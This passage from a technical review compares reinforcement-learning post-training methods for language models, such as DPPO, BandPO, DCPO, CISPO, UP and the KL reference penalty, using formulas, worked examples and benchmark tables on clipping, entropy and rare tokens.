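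The published formula also implies weak protection. In the tabular case, the added penalty moves each logit in proportion to the difference between the token's probability in the filtered copy and its current probability. Suppose "Wait" has probability 0.01 and the filter removes other tokens with a combined probability of 0.05. Its probability in the copy is then about 0.0105, so the added penalty pushes its logit up by about 0.0005η. Sampling "Wait" with an advantage of −1 pushes the logit down by 0.99η, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if its current probability fell almost to zero, the upward push couldn't exceed about 0.0105η. The formula alone doesn't explain how the method could save a token, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

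Those results are mostly good. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks. Clipping has no effect with one update per batch, so the paper tests Clip-Higher only with eight updates.

| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 51.1% | 47.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 8 | 56.2% | 51.5% |
| Lp-Reg | 8 | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| GRPO | 1 | 57.4% | 48.6% |
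| Lp-Reg | 1 | 60.2% | 52.5% |

Lp-Reg with one update per batch had the highest average on both models, and a longer run on the 32B model stayed stable for 3,000 steps. With eight updates per batch, it did slightly worse than Clip-Higher on the 32B model. Each figure is the best score during training, which tends to favor methods whose scores fluctuate.

The ablations on the 14B model support the selective design. Without the noise filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. Applying the penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of those with the lowest probability, brought no improvement. Protecting rare tokens in both rewarded and penalized responses still beat GRPO, but the model learned faster when only those in penalized responses were protected. This difference in learning speed is better evidence than the changing probabilities of "wait" that penalizing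 responses causes some of the damage.

Qi and colleagues found that stronger penalties on rare tokens speed up learning, whereas Lp-Reg protects some rare tokens from penalties. The two are compatible if penalties are appropriate for all but a small minority of rare tokens. Lp-Reg removes the lower clipping limit for every token and adds protection for no more than 1% of them.

### Clip-Higher in later runs

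The Lp-Reg experiments are also a larger test of Clip-Higher than the original ablation. With eight updates per batch, Clip-Higher scored 5.0 points above GRPO on the 14B model and 4.2 points above it on the 32B model. GRPO with one update per batch, which avoids clipping, did slightly better than Clip-Higher on the 14B model, as we would expect if clipping were causing much of the harm. But on the 32B model Clip-Higher was still nearly three points better, so avoiding clipping isn't always enough to match it.

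Clip-Higher can also raise entropy too much. On the 14B model, entropy rose continuously under Clip-Higher, whereas under Lp-Reg it fell, recovered and then leveled off as accuracy stopped improving. Clip-Higher's upper limit is fixed, so it has no way to stop the rise once entropy is high enough.

Verma (2026) describes similar trouble with a search agent in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. The fourth used Clip-Higher, which Verma concluded isn't enough on its own. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which restricts updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

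## Limits that depend on the token's probability

Clip-Higher gives every token the same pair of ratio limits, but several other methods vary the limits with the token's probability. Most of them draw on the theory behind PPO, which concerns how far the whole next-token distribution moves rather than the ratio of a single token.

### Total variation and the trust region

One measure of how far a distribution has moved is the total variation distance:

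D_TV(s) = ½ Σ_v |π_θ(v | s) − π_old(v | s)|

The total variation distance between the old and new policies is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. If "Wait" rises from 0.01 to 0.03, "So" falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and no other token changes, the distance is 0.02.

The responses in a batch come from the old policy, so training can only estimate how well the current policy would do. For language models, Qi and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the estimate can be:

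J(π_θ) − J(π_old) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1) D_max²

L = E { R Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) }

J is a policy's average reward, L is the improvement estimated from the old policy's responses, and R is the reward of a response. ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T is the maximum response length, and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any context. If D_max is small enough, an update that raises L must also raise J. The trust region is the set of policies that are this close to the old one.

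The bound is much too loose to set a practical limit. With rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, D_max would have to stay below about 0.0002 to keep the error term under 0.1. At 0.15, a common threshold in the methods below, the error term is about 45,000. A second bound in the same paper uses average distances and suits long responses better, but it would still require an average of 0.000025 per token. The theory gives a reason to measure total variation, but it doesn't guarantee that training with a practical threshold will improve the model.

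The probability ratio is related to this distance by a simple identity:

D_TV(s) = ½ E |ρ_v − 1|, with v sampled from π_old

PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token it sampled, so it estimates an average over the vocabulary from a single sample. In the example above, half of |ρ − 1| is 1 if the model sampled "Wait", 0.011 if it sampled "So" and 0 if it sampled "Then". The weighted average of these values is 0.02, which is correct, but the estimate from "Wait" alone is fifty times too high.

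The same error explains the earlier contrast between a rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a common one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The one-sample estimate of total variation is 49.5 for the rare token, although total variation can never exceed 1, and 0.096 for the common one. PPO therefore blocks further movement for the rare token and allows it for the common one, even though the common token's probability has changed about 19 times as much.

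### How DPPO works

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's one-sided mask but tests the distance D_t between the old and current distributions instead of the ratio:

M_t = 0 if A_t > 0, ρ_t > 1 and D_t > δ

M_t = 0 if A_t < 0, ρ_t < 1 and D_t > δ

M_t = 1 otherwise

A token loses its gradient only if the distribution has moved by more than δ and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. D_t, which measures how far the distribution has moved, can be the total variation distance or the KL divergence.

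An exact calculation would need two full distributions at every position, with more than 100,000 probabilities each, which takes too much memory. DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single token, so total variation becomes the change in the sampled token's own probability:

D_t = |π_θ(o_t | s_t) − π_old(o_t | s_t)|

The top-K version keeps the K most probable tokens under the old policy (20 in the experiments) plus the sampled one, and merges the rest. Both versions can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it, because merging tokens hides movement between them. Suppose the probability of the sampled token, "Wait", has barely changed, but 0.2 of probability has moved from "So" to "Then". The binary distance is close to zero, while the top-K distance is 0.2. In a test on a 30B model the two versions performed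 about equally well, so this hidden movement seems to matter little in practice.

With the binary version and δ = 0.15, "Wait" can rise from 0.01 to 0.16 before it loses its gradient. It has no lower limit, because a token at 0.01 can't lose 0.15. DPPO lets every token below about 0.54 rise further than Clip-Higher does, and every token below 0.75 fall further. Only common tokens get tighter limits. For example, "So", at 0.9, can fall to 0.75 instead of 0.72.

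### Stability tests

The tests used 1,460 problems that a 1.5B model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close with both total variation and KL. The methods without any limit collapsed despite learning rates of only about 0.000001.

Blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse, although these penalties made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalizing a high-probability token damages what the model has learned, but they didn't test this explanation. They looked only at penalized samples, arguing that rewards are usually safe, so the experiment doesn't rule out that rewards can also destabilize training.

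The larger runs used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five setups: Qwen3-8B-Base, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The baselines were GRPO with Clip-Higher and CISPO, which limits the weight of a token's gradient instead of the change in the token's probability. DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. CISPO collapsed on the plain 30B base model, and GRPO with Clip-Higher was unstable on the 30B reasoning model.

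For mixture-of-experts models such as these, the training software often has to reuse the sampling software's choice of subnetworks for each token. DPPO did better without this technique than the baselines did with it. DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct when a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses. Its advantage over GRPO is therefore not specific to mathematics, though higher scores from a reward model don't always mean better responses.

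### Ranges calculated from the old probability

In 2019, Wang and colleagues calculated their wider limits for improbable actions by asking how far an action's probability could move if the whole distribution stayed within a KL divergence of δ from the old one. The extreme cases occur when all the other actions keep their relative proportions. For an action with old probability p, the limits are the two values of ρ that solve:

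(1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − pρ)] − p ln ρ = δ

The method's adaptive clipping range is never narrower than PPO's fixed one. In the example where ordinary PPO got stuck on an inferior action in about 30% of trials, the method found the best action in nearly all trials. A plain policy gradient did too, which suggests that fixed clipping caused PPO to get stuck. On four of six simulated robot tasks, the method reached a target score in about three fifths as many steps as PPO.

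Wang and colleagues set δ from PPO's ε and the highest old probabilities in the batch. If the highest were 0.5, an action with an old probability of 0.01 could move to anywhere between about 0.0005 and 0.045. This rule would fail in a language model, because nearly every batch contains tokens with probabilities above 0.83, for which it gives an infinite δ.

*BandPO* (March 2026) uses the same equation for language models but fixes δ at 0.05. A token with probability 0.01 can then move between about 0.000025 and 0.078. The method can also use other distances, such as total variation, which gives ratio limits of 1 ± δ/p, the same as in binary DPPO.

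Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, took a different route. They started from the extra variance that the probability ratio adds to the gradient, and limited |ρ − 1| multiplied by the token's current probability. Since the current probability is ρp, this gives a quadratic in ρ, from which they get the limits:

upper limit: ½ + ½√(1 + 4ε_high/p)

lower limit: ½ + ½√(max(1 − 4ε_low/p, 0))

With ε_high = 0.2 and ε_low = 0.16, DCPO lets a token with an old probability of 0.01 move between 0.005 and 0.05. The upper limit on the ratio grows roughly as 1/√p, where p is the token's old probability, and DCPO caps it at 10. For tokens with p below 0.64, the original condition holds at every ratio under 1 and so implies no lower limit, but DCPO still sets one at half the old probability.

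The table compares the ranges at typical settings.

| Method | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0.72 to 1 |
| DCPO | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.69 to 1 |
| BandPO, KL | 0.000025 to 0.078 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| DPPO, binary total variation | 0 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 1 |

If a token at 0.001 moved up to its limit in every rollout step, it would pass 0.5 after 4 steps with DPPO, 5 with BandPO and 6 with DCPO, compared with 35 under PPO. But a single sample is unlikely to move a token as far as the three wider limits allow. In the tabular example, one gradient step with ηA = 0.1 raises "Wait" from 0.0100 to 0.0120, and it would take 18 such steps in a row to pass 0.16. The wider limits therefore have almost no effect on rare tokens, and how fast their probabilities rise depends on the size and frequency of the gradients.

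### Do rare tokens explain the gains?

*BandPO* provides the best evidence on this question because it includes a version that loosens the limits on more probable tokens to match Clip-Higher, so the two methods differ mainly in that this version has looser limits on less probable tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per question.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
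|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 47.4% |

On the two smaller models, the relaxed version did no better than Clip-Higher, so the whole gain came from the tighter limits on common tokens. On the 7B and 8B models, most of the gain remained when those limits were loose. The benefit of looser limits on rare tokens therefore depends on the model, and preventing large changes to common tokens may matter just as much.

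The wider limits changed which tokens lost their gradients. On the 3B model, rewarded tokens with probabilities below 0.2 made up about 20% of all clipped tokens under fixed limits, and up to 60% in the first 50 steps of ordinary GRPO. Under BandPO the share was almost zero, although total clipping was similar to GRPO's. Entropy settled at about 0.2 under BandPO, compared with 0.02 under GRPO.

DCPO's results are harder to interpret because the full method also changes how it computes advantages and averages the loss. It beat DAPO by 2.8 points on a 7B model, but by only 0.4 points on a 1.5B model and 0.1 on a 14B model, and it scored 0.4 points lower on a 3B model. In a separate test on the 7B model, the new limits alone beat both GRPO and DAPO. Yang and colleagues found that after about 60 steps, 95% of that model's sampled tokens had probabilities above 0.9. PPO's upper limit can't affect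 such tokens, so any benefit from widening it must come from the other 5%.

### CISPO and UP

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, puts no limit on a token's movement. It keeps the gradient of every sampled token and caps only the weight that the probability ratio gives it:

g_t = min(ρ_t, c) A_t ∇ ln π_θ(o_t | s_t)

CISPO treats the capped ratio min(ρ_t, c) as a constant when computing the gradient, so reaching the cap c doesn't set the gradient to zero. If the token "Wait" has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5, PPO gives it no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 1.28 gives its gradient a weight of 1.28.

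Like Clip-Higher, CISPO was meant to stop rewarded rare tokens from losing their gradients. But it also places no limit on penalties. The probability of "So" can therefore fall from 0.9 toward zero within one rollout step, and large falls of this kind caused the collapse in the 1.5B test. CISPO also collapsed in that test, sooner than the same method without a cap on the weight. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap biases the update because it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens, whose ratios vary the most.

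Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, treat rewards and penalties differently. Penalized tokens keep the usual clipping. For rewarded tokens, UP replaces the old probability in the ratio with the current one:

ρ̃_t = π_θ(o_t | s_t) / sg(π_θ(o_t | s_t))

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the denominator as a constant. ρ̃_t is therefore always 1, and the gradient is A_t ∇ ln π_θ, without any ratio or limit. A rewarded "Wait" keeps getting this gradient at any probability. If it is penalized, its lower limit is still 0.008.

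UP scales up the gradients of rewarded tokens less than removing PPO's upper limit would. If a rewarded token has risen from 0.01 to 0.03, an unclipped ratio multiplies its gradient by 3, while UP multiplies it by 1. Fan and colleagues describe UP as equivalent to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Strictly, this holds only for the first update on a batch, because later updates still use samples from the old policy, while REINFORCE uses samples from the current one.

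Two tests on Qwen3-14B-Base support the design. When Fan and colleagues kept the old ratio but removed its upper limit, training was stable for about 80 steps, and then the gradient norm rose to 10^13. This is surprising, because removing the upper limit helped a 7B model in experiments by Park and colleagues. When Fan and colleagues applied UP's unlimited gradient to penalties as well, training broke down within 25 steps. This agrees with the finding that penalties are the greater danger, but the test was harsh because a penalty's weight stayed at 1 however improbable the token became. With an ordinary ratio, the weight would shrink along with the token's probability.

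On the same model, UP's best average score on AIME 2024 was 51.2%, compared with 47.7% for DAPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 80.5% to 81.8%, a gain of less than half a question on a 30-question test. These results are good evidence that UP made correct answers more frequent, but little evidence that it solved additional problems. Entropy also kept rising in UP's 8B run, and the method has no mechanism to stop the rise if it becomes harmful.

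### Criticisms of DPPO

Two papers from June 2026 argue that DPPO's limit is still too crude. Both share an author with the original DPPO paper, Xiangxin Zhou.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, object to the hard mask. Like PPO's clip, it removes a token's gradient abruptly at the limit and never pushes the token back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by a weight that changes gradually:

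w_t = 1 − sign(A_t(ρ_t − 1)) |π_θ(o_t | s_t) − π_old(o_t | s_t)| / δ

With δ = 0.15, a rewarded "Wait" token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.085 gets half its gradient. At 0.16 it gets none, and above that the gradient reverses. If the probability has fallen below 0.01 despite the reward, the weight on the gradient is slightly greater than 1, which helps the probability recover.

DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings tested, which covered models from 1.5B to 35B parameters and included runs with low-precision arithmetic. Training with a similar smooth penalty based on the ratio often collapsed at low precision. The form of the limit is especially important because very rare tokens are not negligible. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 7.8% of sampled tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

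The paper gives DRPO's threshold δ as 12.5, which is unclear because a probability can't change by more than 1. A threshold of 12.5 would keep the weight between 0.92 and 1.08, and the gradient would never reverse. If 12.5 is instead the coefficient 1/(2δ) in the underlying penalty, δ is 0.04. This second reading fits the paper's results better, since a version that applied the smooth weight only outside DPPO's limits performed about as well as full DRPO.

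In the same experiments, training with no limit did well in three of the six settings, sometimes better than training with a poorly chosen limit. In the other three, performance dropped during training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the same threshold at every position. A change near the start of a response alters the context of everything that follows, while a change at the end affects almost nothing else. Small changes also add up. Their method, CPPO, makes two adjustments:

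1. The threshold rises steadily along the response, from δ at the first token to 1.25δ at the last possible position.
2. A budget, δ_b, applies to the weighted average change over all the tokens so far. Once the average exceeds δ_b, the threshold for the next token shrinks.

The budget can tightly limit how far a forking token's probability rises. Suppose δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015, and the probabilities of the first 100 tokens have changed by 0.016 on average. Ignoring the small position weights, the threshold for the next token is 0.15 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.05, so the probability of "Wait" at that point could rise from 0.01 to only about 0.06. After 200 such tokens, the threshold would be negative, and the mask would block any update that moved "Wait" further from its old probability.

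Each adjustment alone improved on DPPO, and combining them worked best. Assigning the same thresholds to random positions worked less well, so their order matters as well as their variation. Mao and colleagues also tried a gradual version of their mask and found it no better than the hard one. Their gradual mask only weakens the gradient near the limit, whereas DRPO reverses it beyond the limit, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict DRPO's results.

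### Comparisons on the same models

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models with several of these methods. The table shows each method's best average score on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Model | GRPO with Clip-Higher | CISPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 28.8% | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 31.1% |
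| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2% | Collapsed | 49.2% | 54.8% |

CISPO did slightly better than DPPO on the three smaller models but collapsed on the largest, a mixture-of-experts model. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues measured average scores of 55.8% for GRPO, 59.4% for CISPO, 59.5% for DPPO and 61.3% for UP on five mathematics benchmarks. The claim that CISPO is unstable therefore holds for the 30B base model, where two papers report a collapse, but not for every model. In both comparisons, the paper's own method scored highest, and many of the differences are small.

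The evidence covers models from 1.5B to 35B parameters. Those above 14B are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3B parameters per token. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. None of these papers compares DPPO directly with DCPO or BandPO.

The experiments measure accuracy, entropy and the share of clipped tokens, but not how quickly rewards raise the probability of a particular token that starts at 0.01, or of a behavior that starts in one response in a thousand. They also don't show what happens to useful rare tokens under DPPO, which lets penalties reduce a token's probability to zero once it is below the threshold δ.

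## The KL penalty toward the reference policy

Unlike the clipping limits, the KL penalty doesn't reset with every batch, so it can stop a rewarded behavior from becoming dominant and a penalized one from disappearing. How well it does either depends on β and on how the software estimates the penalty.

### The best policy under a penalty

With a penalty of strength β, the aim of training is to maximize:

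J(π) = E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. A single policy maximizes J:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref exp(R/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives this identity for any reference distribution.

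Suppose a behavior earns one point more than everything else the model might do. Its odds, meaning its probability divided by one minus its probability, end up exp(1/β) times as high as under the reference policy. If it earns one point less, its odds shrink by the same factor. For a behavior that starts at 0.001:

| β | Odds change by a factor of | Endpoint if rewarded | Endpoint if penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
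| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 | 0.00037 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.0000067 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 0.000000045 |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.99999999 | 1.4 × 10^−14 |

The probability of a penalized behavior never reaches zero, but at β = 0.04 the behavior would appear about once in 72 trillion responses. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the probability would fall by a factor of exp(1000). At such values, the policy that training would converge to is practically the same as without a KL penalty, and a training run stops long before reaching it.

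The formula also implies that two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out. A rare behavior therefore stays rare if common responses earn the same reward. Suppose checking the algebra always leads to the right answer and has probability 0.001, while the model's other responses are right half the time. Even with β close to zero, the probability of checking rises only to 0.002, because the probability of every other right answer grows by the same factor. In a small test with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions at every β above zero.

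### Division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides the reward part of its objective by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, but it doesn't divide the KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, the update follows ∇p/σ − β∇KL, where p is the success rate. This has the same direction as ∇p − βσ∇KL, so the effective penalty strength is βσ, which varies by prompt.

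In groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes a β of 0.2 act like roughly 0.1 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.001. If a behavior starts at 0.001 and is the only one that earns a reward, it ends at 0.13 without the division and above 0.9999 with it, because the reward term now outweighs the penalty at every probability in between. A β from a paper that uses Dr. GRPO therefore has a different effect in ordinary GRPO.

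### The pull on a sampled token

PPO and GRPO usually estimate the KL divergence from the sampled token alone. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio ln(π_θ/π_ref). PPO implementations subtract β times K1 from the reward, so it acts on the token like an extra advantage of:

−β ln(π_θ / π_ref)

GRPO uses an estimator called K3:

K3 = π_ref/π_θ − 1 − ln(π_ref/π_θ)

K3 has the same average as K1 when the samples come from the current policy. It is never negative and usually less noisy. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, where the software differentiates it, and the derivative acts like an extra advantage of:

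β(π_ref/π_θ − 1)

These two expressions differ greatly for rare tokens. Suppose "Wait" has probability 0.01 under the reference policy and β is 0.04, as in the original GRPO experiments. The table shows the extra advantage when the model samples "Wait", and the average push on the token's logit each time the context occurs, in units of the step size η. The averages assume that the other tokens' probabilities have stayed in the same proportions to one another.

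| Current probability of "Wait" | Penalty | Extra advantage when sampled | Average push per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | K1 in the reward | −0.16 | −0.046 |
| 0.5 | K3 in the loss | −0.04 | −0.020 |
| 0.0001 | K1 in the reward | +0.18 | +0.000018 |
| 0.0001 | K3 in the loss | +3.96 | +0.00040 |

When "Wait" has become common, GRPO's KL penalty pulls its probability down only a quarter as strongly as PPO's does each time the model samples it. GRPO's downward pull can never exceed β, so a moderate positive advantage easily outweighs it. When "Wait" has become very rare, GRPO's upward pull is more than 20 times as strong as PPO's. Its strength is then 3.96, while advantages in a group of 16 can't exceed 3.87 in size, so it would outweigh even the most negative advantage.

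But the model has to sample "Wait" first. At a probability of 0.0001, that happens once in 10,000 visits on average. Until then, the penalty affects "Wait" only through updates on other tokens.

### The opposite KL divergence

The average K3 pull has a simple form. An earlier formula gave the average change in a token's logit as ηπ_v(A_v − Ā). Inserting β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) for the advantage, whose average over the vocabulary is zero, gives:

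E[Δz_v] = ηβ(π_ref(v) − π_θ(v))

This is a gradient step on the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which averages the log-ratio over the reference policy's tokens. The penalty in GRPO's objective is the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which averages over the current policy's tokens. K3 correctly estimates the reverse KL's value, but differentiating it gives the forward KL's gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the same result for full responses, with contexts drawn from the current policy.

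The forward KL has a different endpoint. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it for a behavior that starts at probability q and earns one point more than everything else:

p = ½ (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq))

The penalized case follows by applying the formula to the rest of the probability. With q = 0.001:

| β | Endpoint if rewarded | Endpoint if penalized |
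|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.00017 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.000091 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.000038 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0000010 |

These numbers are for a behavior that comes down to a single choice, such as at a forking token, and they leave out the division by σ. At β = 0.04, a penalized behavior settles at about 1/26 of its reference probability, whereas under the reverse KL it would fall by a factor of 72 billion. GRPO's penalty thus puts a meaningful floor under the probability of a suppressed behavior, though it maintains that floor through rare, large pushes.

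*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that both KL directions keep the success rate below 1 whenever the reference policy makes mistakes, and calls the shortfall a correctness gap. Under the forward KL, the gap is roughly β when β is small, so it is about 4% at β = 0.04 and 0.1% at β = 0.001. Under the reverse KL, the gap is negligible at these values unless the correct behavior is extremely rare in the reference policy. Even with β = 0.1, the reverse KL holds a rewarded behavior's final probability below 0.5 only if its probability under the reference policy is less than about 1 in 22,000.

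### Clipped tokens and stale samples

The formulas of Yang and colleagues, who studied how low-probability tokens dominate updates, show that clipping doesn't remove GRPO's penalty. With M as the clipping mask, the weight on a sampled token's gradient is:

M_t ρ_t A_t + β(π_ref/π_θ − 1)

The mask multiplies only the first term. Once a rewarded "Wait" has passed its upper limit, the reward no longer affects it, but the penalty still pulls it toward the reference policy. This pull doesn't depend on the old policy, so it can partly undo an overshoot or make it worse. It makes the overshoot worse if earlier training lowered "Wait" far below its reference probability, because the penalty then keeps raising it after the clip has cut off the reward. In PPO, K1 is part of the advantage, so the mask removes both the reward and the penalty.

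A second problem arises after the first update on a batch. The tokens come from the old policy, while the KL divergence calls for samples from the current one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by multiplying K3 by the probability ratio ρ. The product ρ · π_ref/π_θ equals π_ref/π_old, which doesn't depend on the current weights, so most of the derivative cancels. The extra advantage becomes:

−βρ ln(π_θ / π_ref)

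This is the K1 weight from PPO, multiplied by the probability ratio. The correction therefore makes a difference even at the first update, when ρ is 1 and no sample is stale. A "Wait" token whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001 gets an extra advantage of 0.18 instead of 3.96. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that weighting by the ratio corrects for stale samples, while differentiating the ratio switches the update from the forward to the reverse KL.

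DeepSeek made the change because K3's weights have no upper bound when a token has become much less likely than under the reference policy. This made the updates noisy, and the accumulated noise degraded the model's samples and destabilized training. The change also weakens the average pull on suppressed tokens, making it about 1/20 as strong in the "Wait" example.

### Tests of estimators and placements

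Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling five responses per problem, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. From each response's reward they subtracted the average reward of the other four, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. They evaluated the models on mathematics and college physics, chemistry and biology questions, using three random seeds.

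| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable, best scores | Often unstable |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, lower scores |

The extra advantage on a sampled token explains both failures. Differentiating K1 in the loss gives every sampled token the same extra advantage, −β, whatever its reference probability. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model in any direction.

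K3 in the reward is worse, because K3 is never negative and so can only lower the sampled token's reward. At β = 0.04, a "Wait" whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lose 3.78 points of reward each time the model sampled it. The penalty pushes the token further from the reference policy, which increases the next penalty. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance. For suppressed tokens, the bias also has the wrong sign.

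Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward as the default. But both versions performed better with smaller values of β, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty worked best. The evidence on how to apply a penalty is therefore stronger than the evidence that training needs one.

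The penalty was more useful when responses came from older versions of the model. Shah and colleagues trained a 4B model on arithmetic puzzles with responses from versions 5 to 20 steps old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and both stable forms of the penalty prevented this instability.

Yao and colleagues got a different result with GRPO: all three of their models collapsed when K1 was in the reward. The likely reason is that they divided advantages by the standard deviation, which Shah and colleagues didn't do in their main experiments. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, and the division scales these small differences up to full-sized advantages however small β is.

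Yao and colleagues instead compute the ordinary GRPO advantage first and then subtract the penalty for the sampled token and all later ones:

A_i,t = A_i − β Σ_j≥t ln(π_θ(o_i,j | s_i,j) / π_ref(o_i,j | s_i,j))

Summing the penalty over a token and its continuation matters most at forking tokens. Suppose the probability of "Wait" has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, and the 200 tokens after it have log-ratios averaging 0.05. At β = 0.04, "Wait" gets a penalty of 0.16 for its own change and 0.40 for the continuation. GRPO's K3 term would give it a total penalty of 0.04, because that term leaves out the token's effect on later contexts. If the reference policy would continue the same way after "Wait", the penalty for the continuation is close to zero.

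The table shows the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No penalty | K3 in the loss | Penalty on later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

Penalizing each token for the KL divergence of the tokens after it helped greatly on the largest model, slightly on the smallest and not at all on the 4B model. Zhang and Ba argue against doing this for reasoning models because they find it doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They cite WARP, which penalizes whole responses and scored 10.6% on search-based questions, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. WARP is a different training method, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

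### Moving the reference

If training is supposed to change the model a lot, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference increasingly restricts it. Developers can replace the reference with a recent copy of the model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, and the penalty then measures change from the model's probabilities at that point.

If training reached its optimum before every reset, n rounds with penalty strength β would produce the same policy as a single round with strength β/n. With β = 0.2 and the reverse KL, the probability of a rewarded behavior would rise from 0.001 to 0.13 in the first round and to 0.96 in the second. Shah and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

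Resetting the reference policy also removes the protection for suppressed behaviors, because the penalty is then measured from their lowered probability. Under GRPO's K3 penalty with β = 0.04, a suppressed behavior could fall to 1/26 of its original probability in one round and, after a reset, to roughly 1/700 by the end of the second.

Zhang's method takes this furthest and uses the policy that sampled the responses as the reference. The penalty then limits each step, much as clipping does, but doesn't limit how far the policy drifts from the original model over many steps.

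Zhang and Ba let the reference follow the model gradually, as a moving average of its weights:

θ_ref ← 0.99 θ_ref + 0.01 θ

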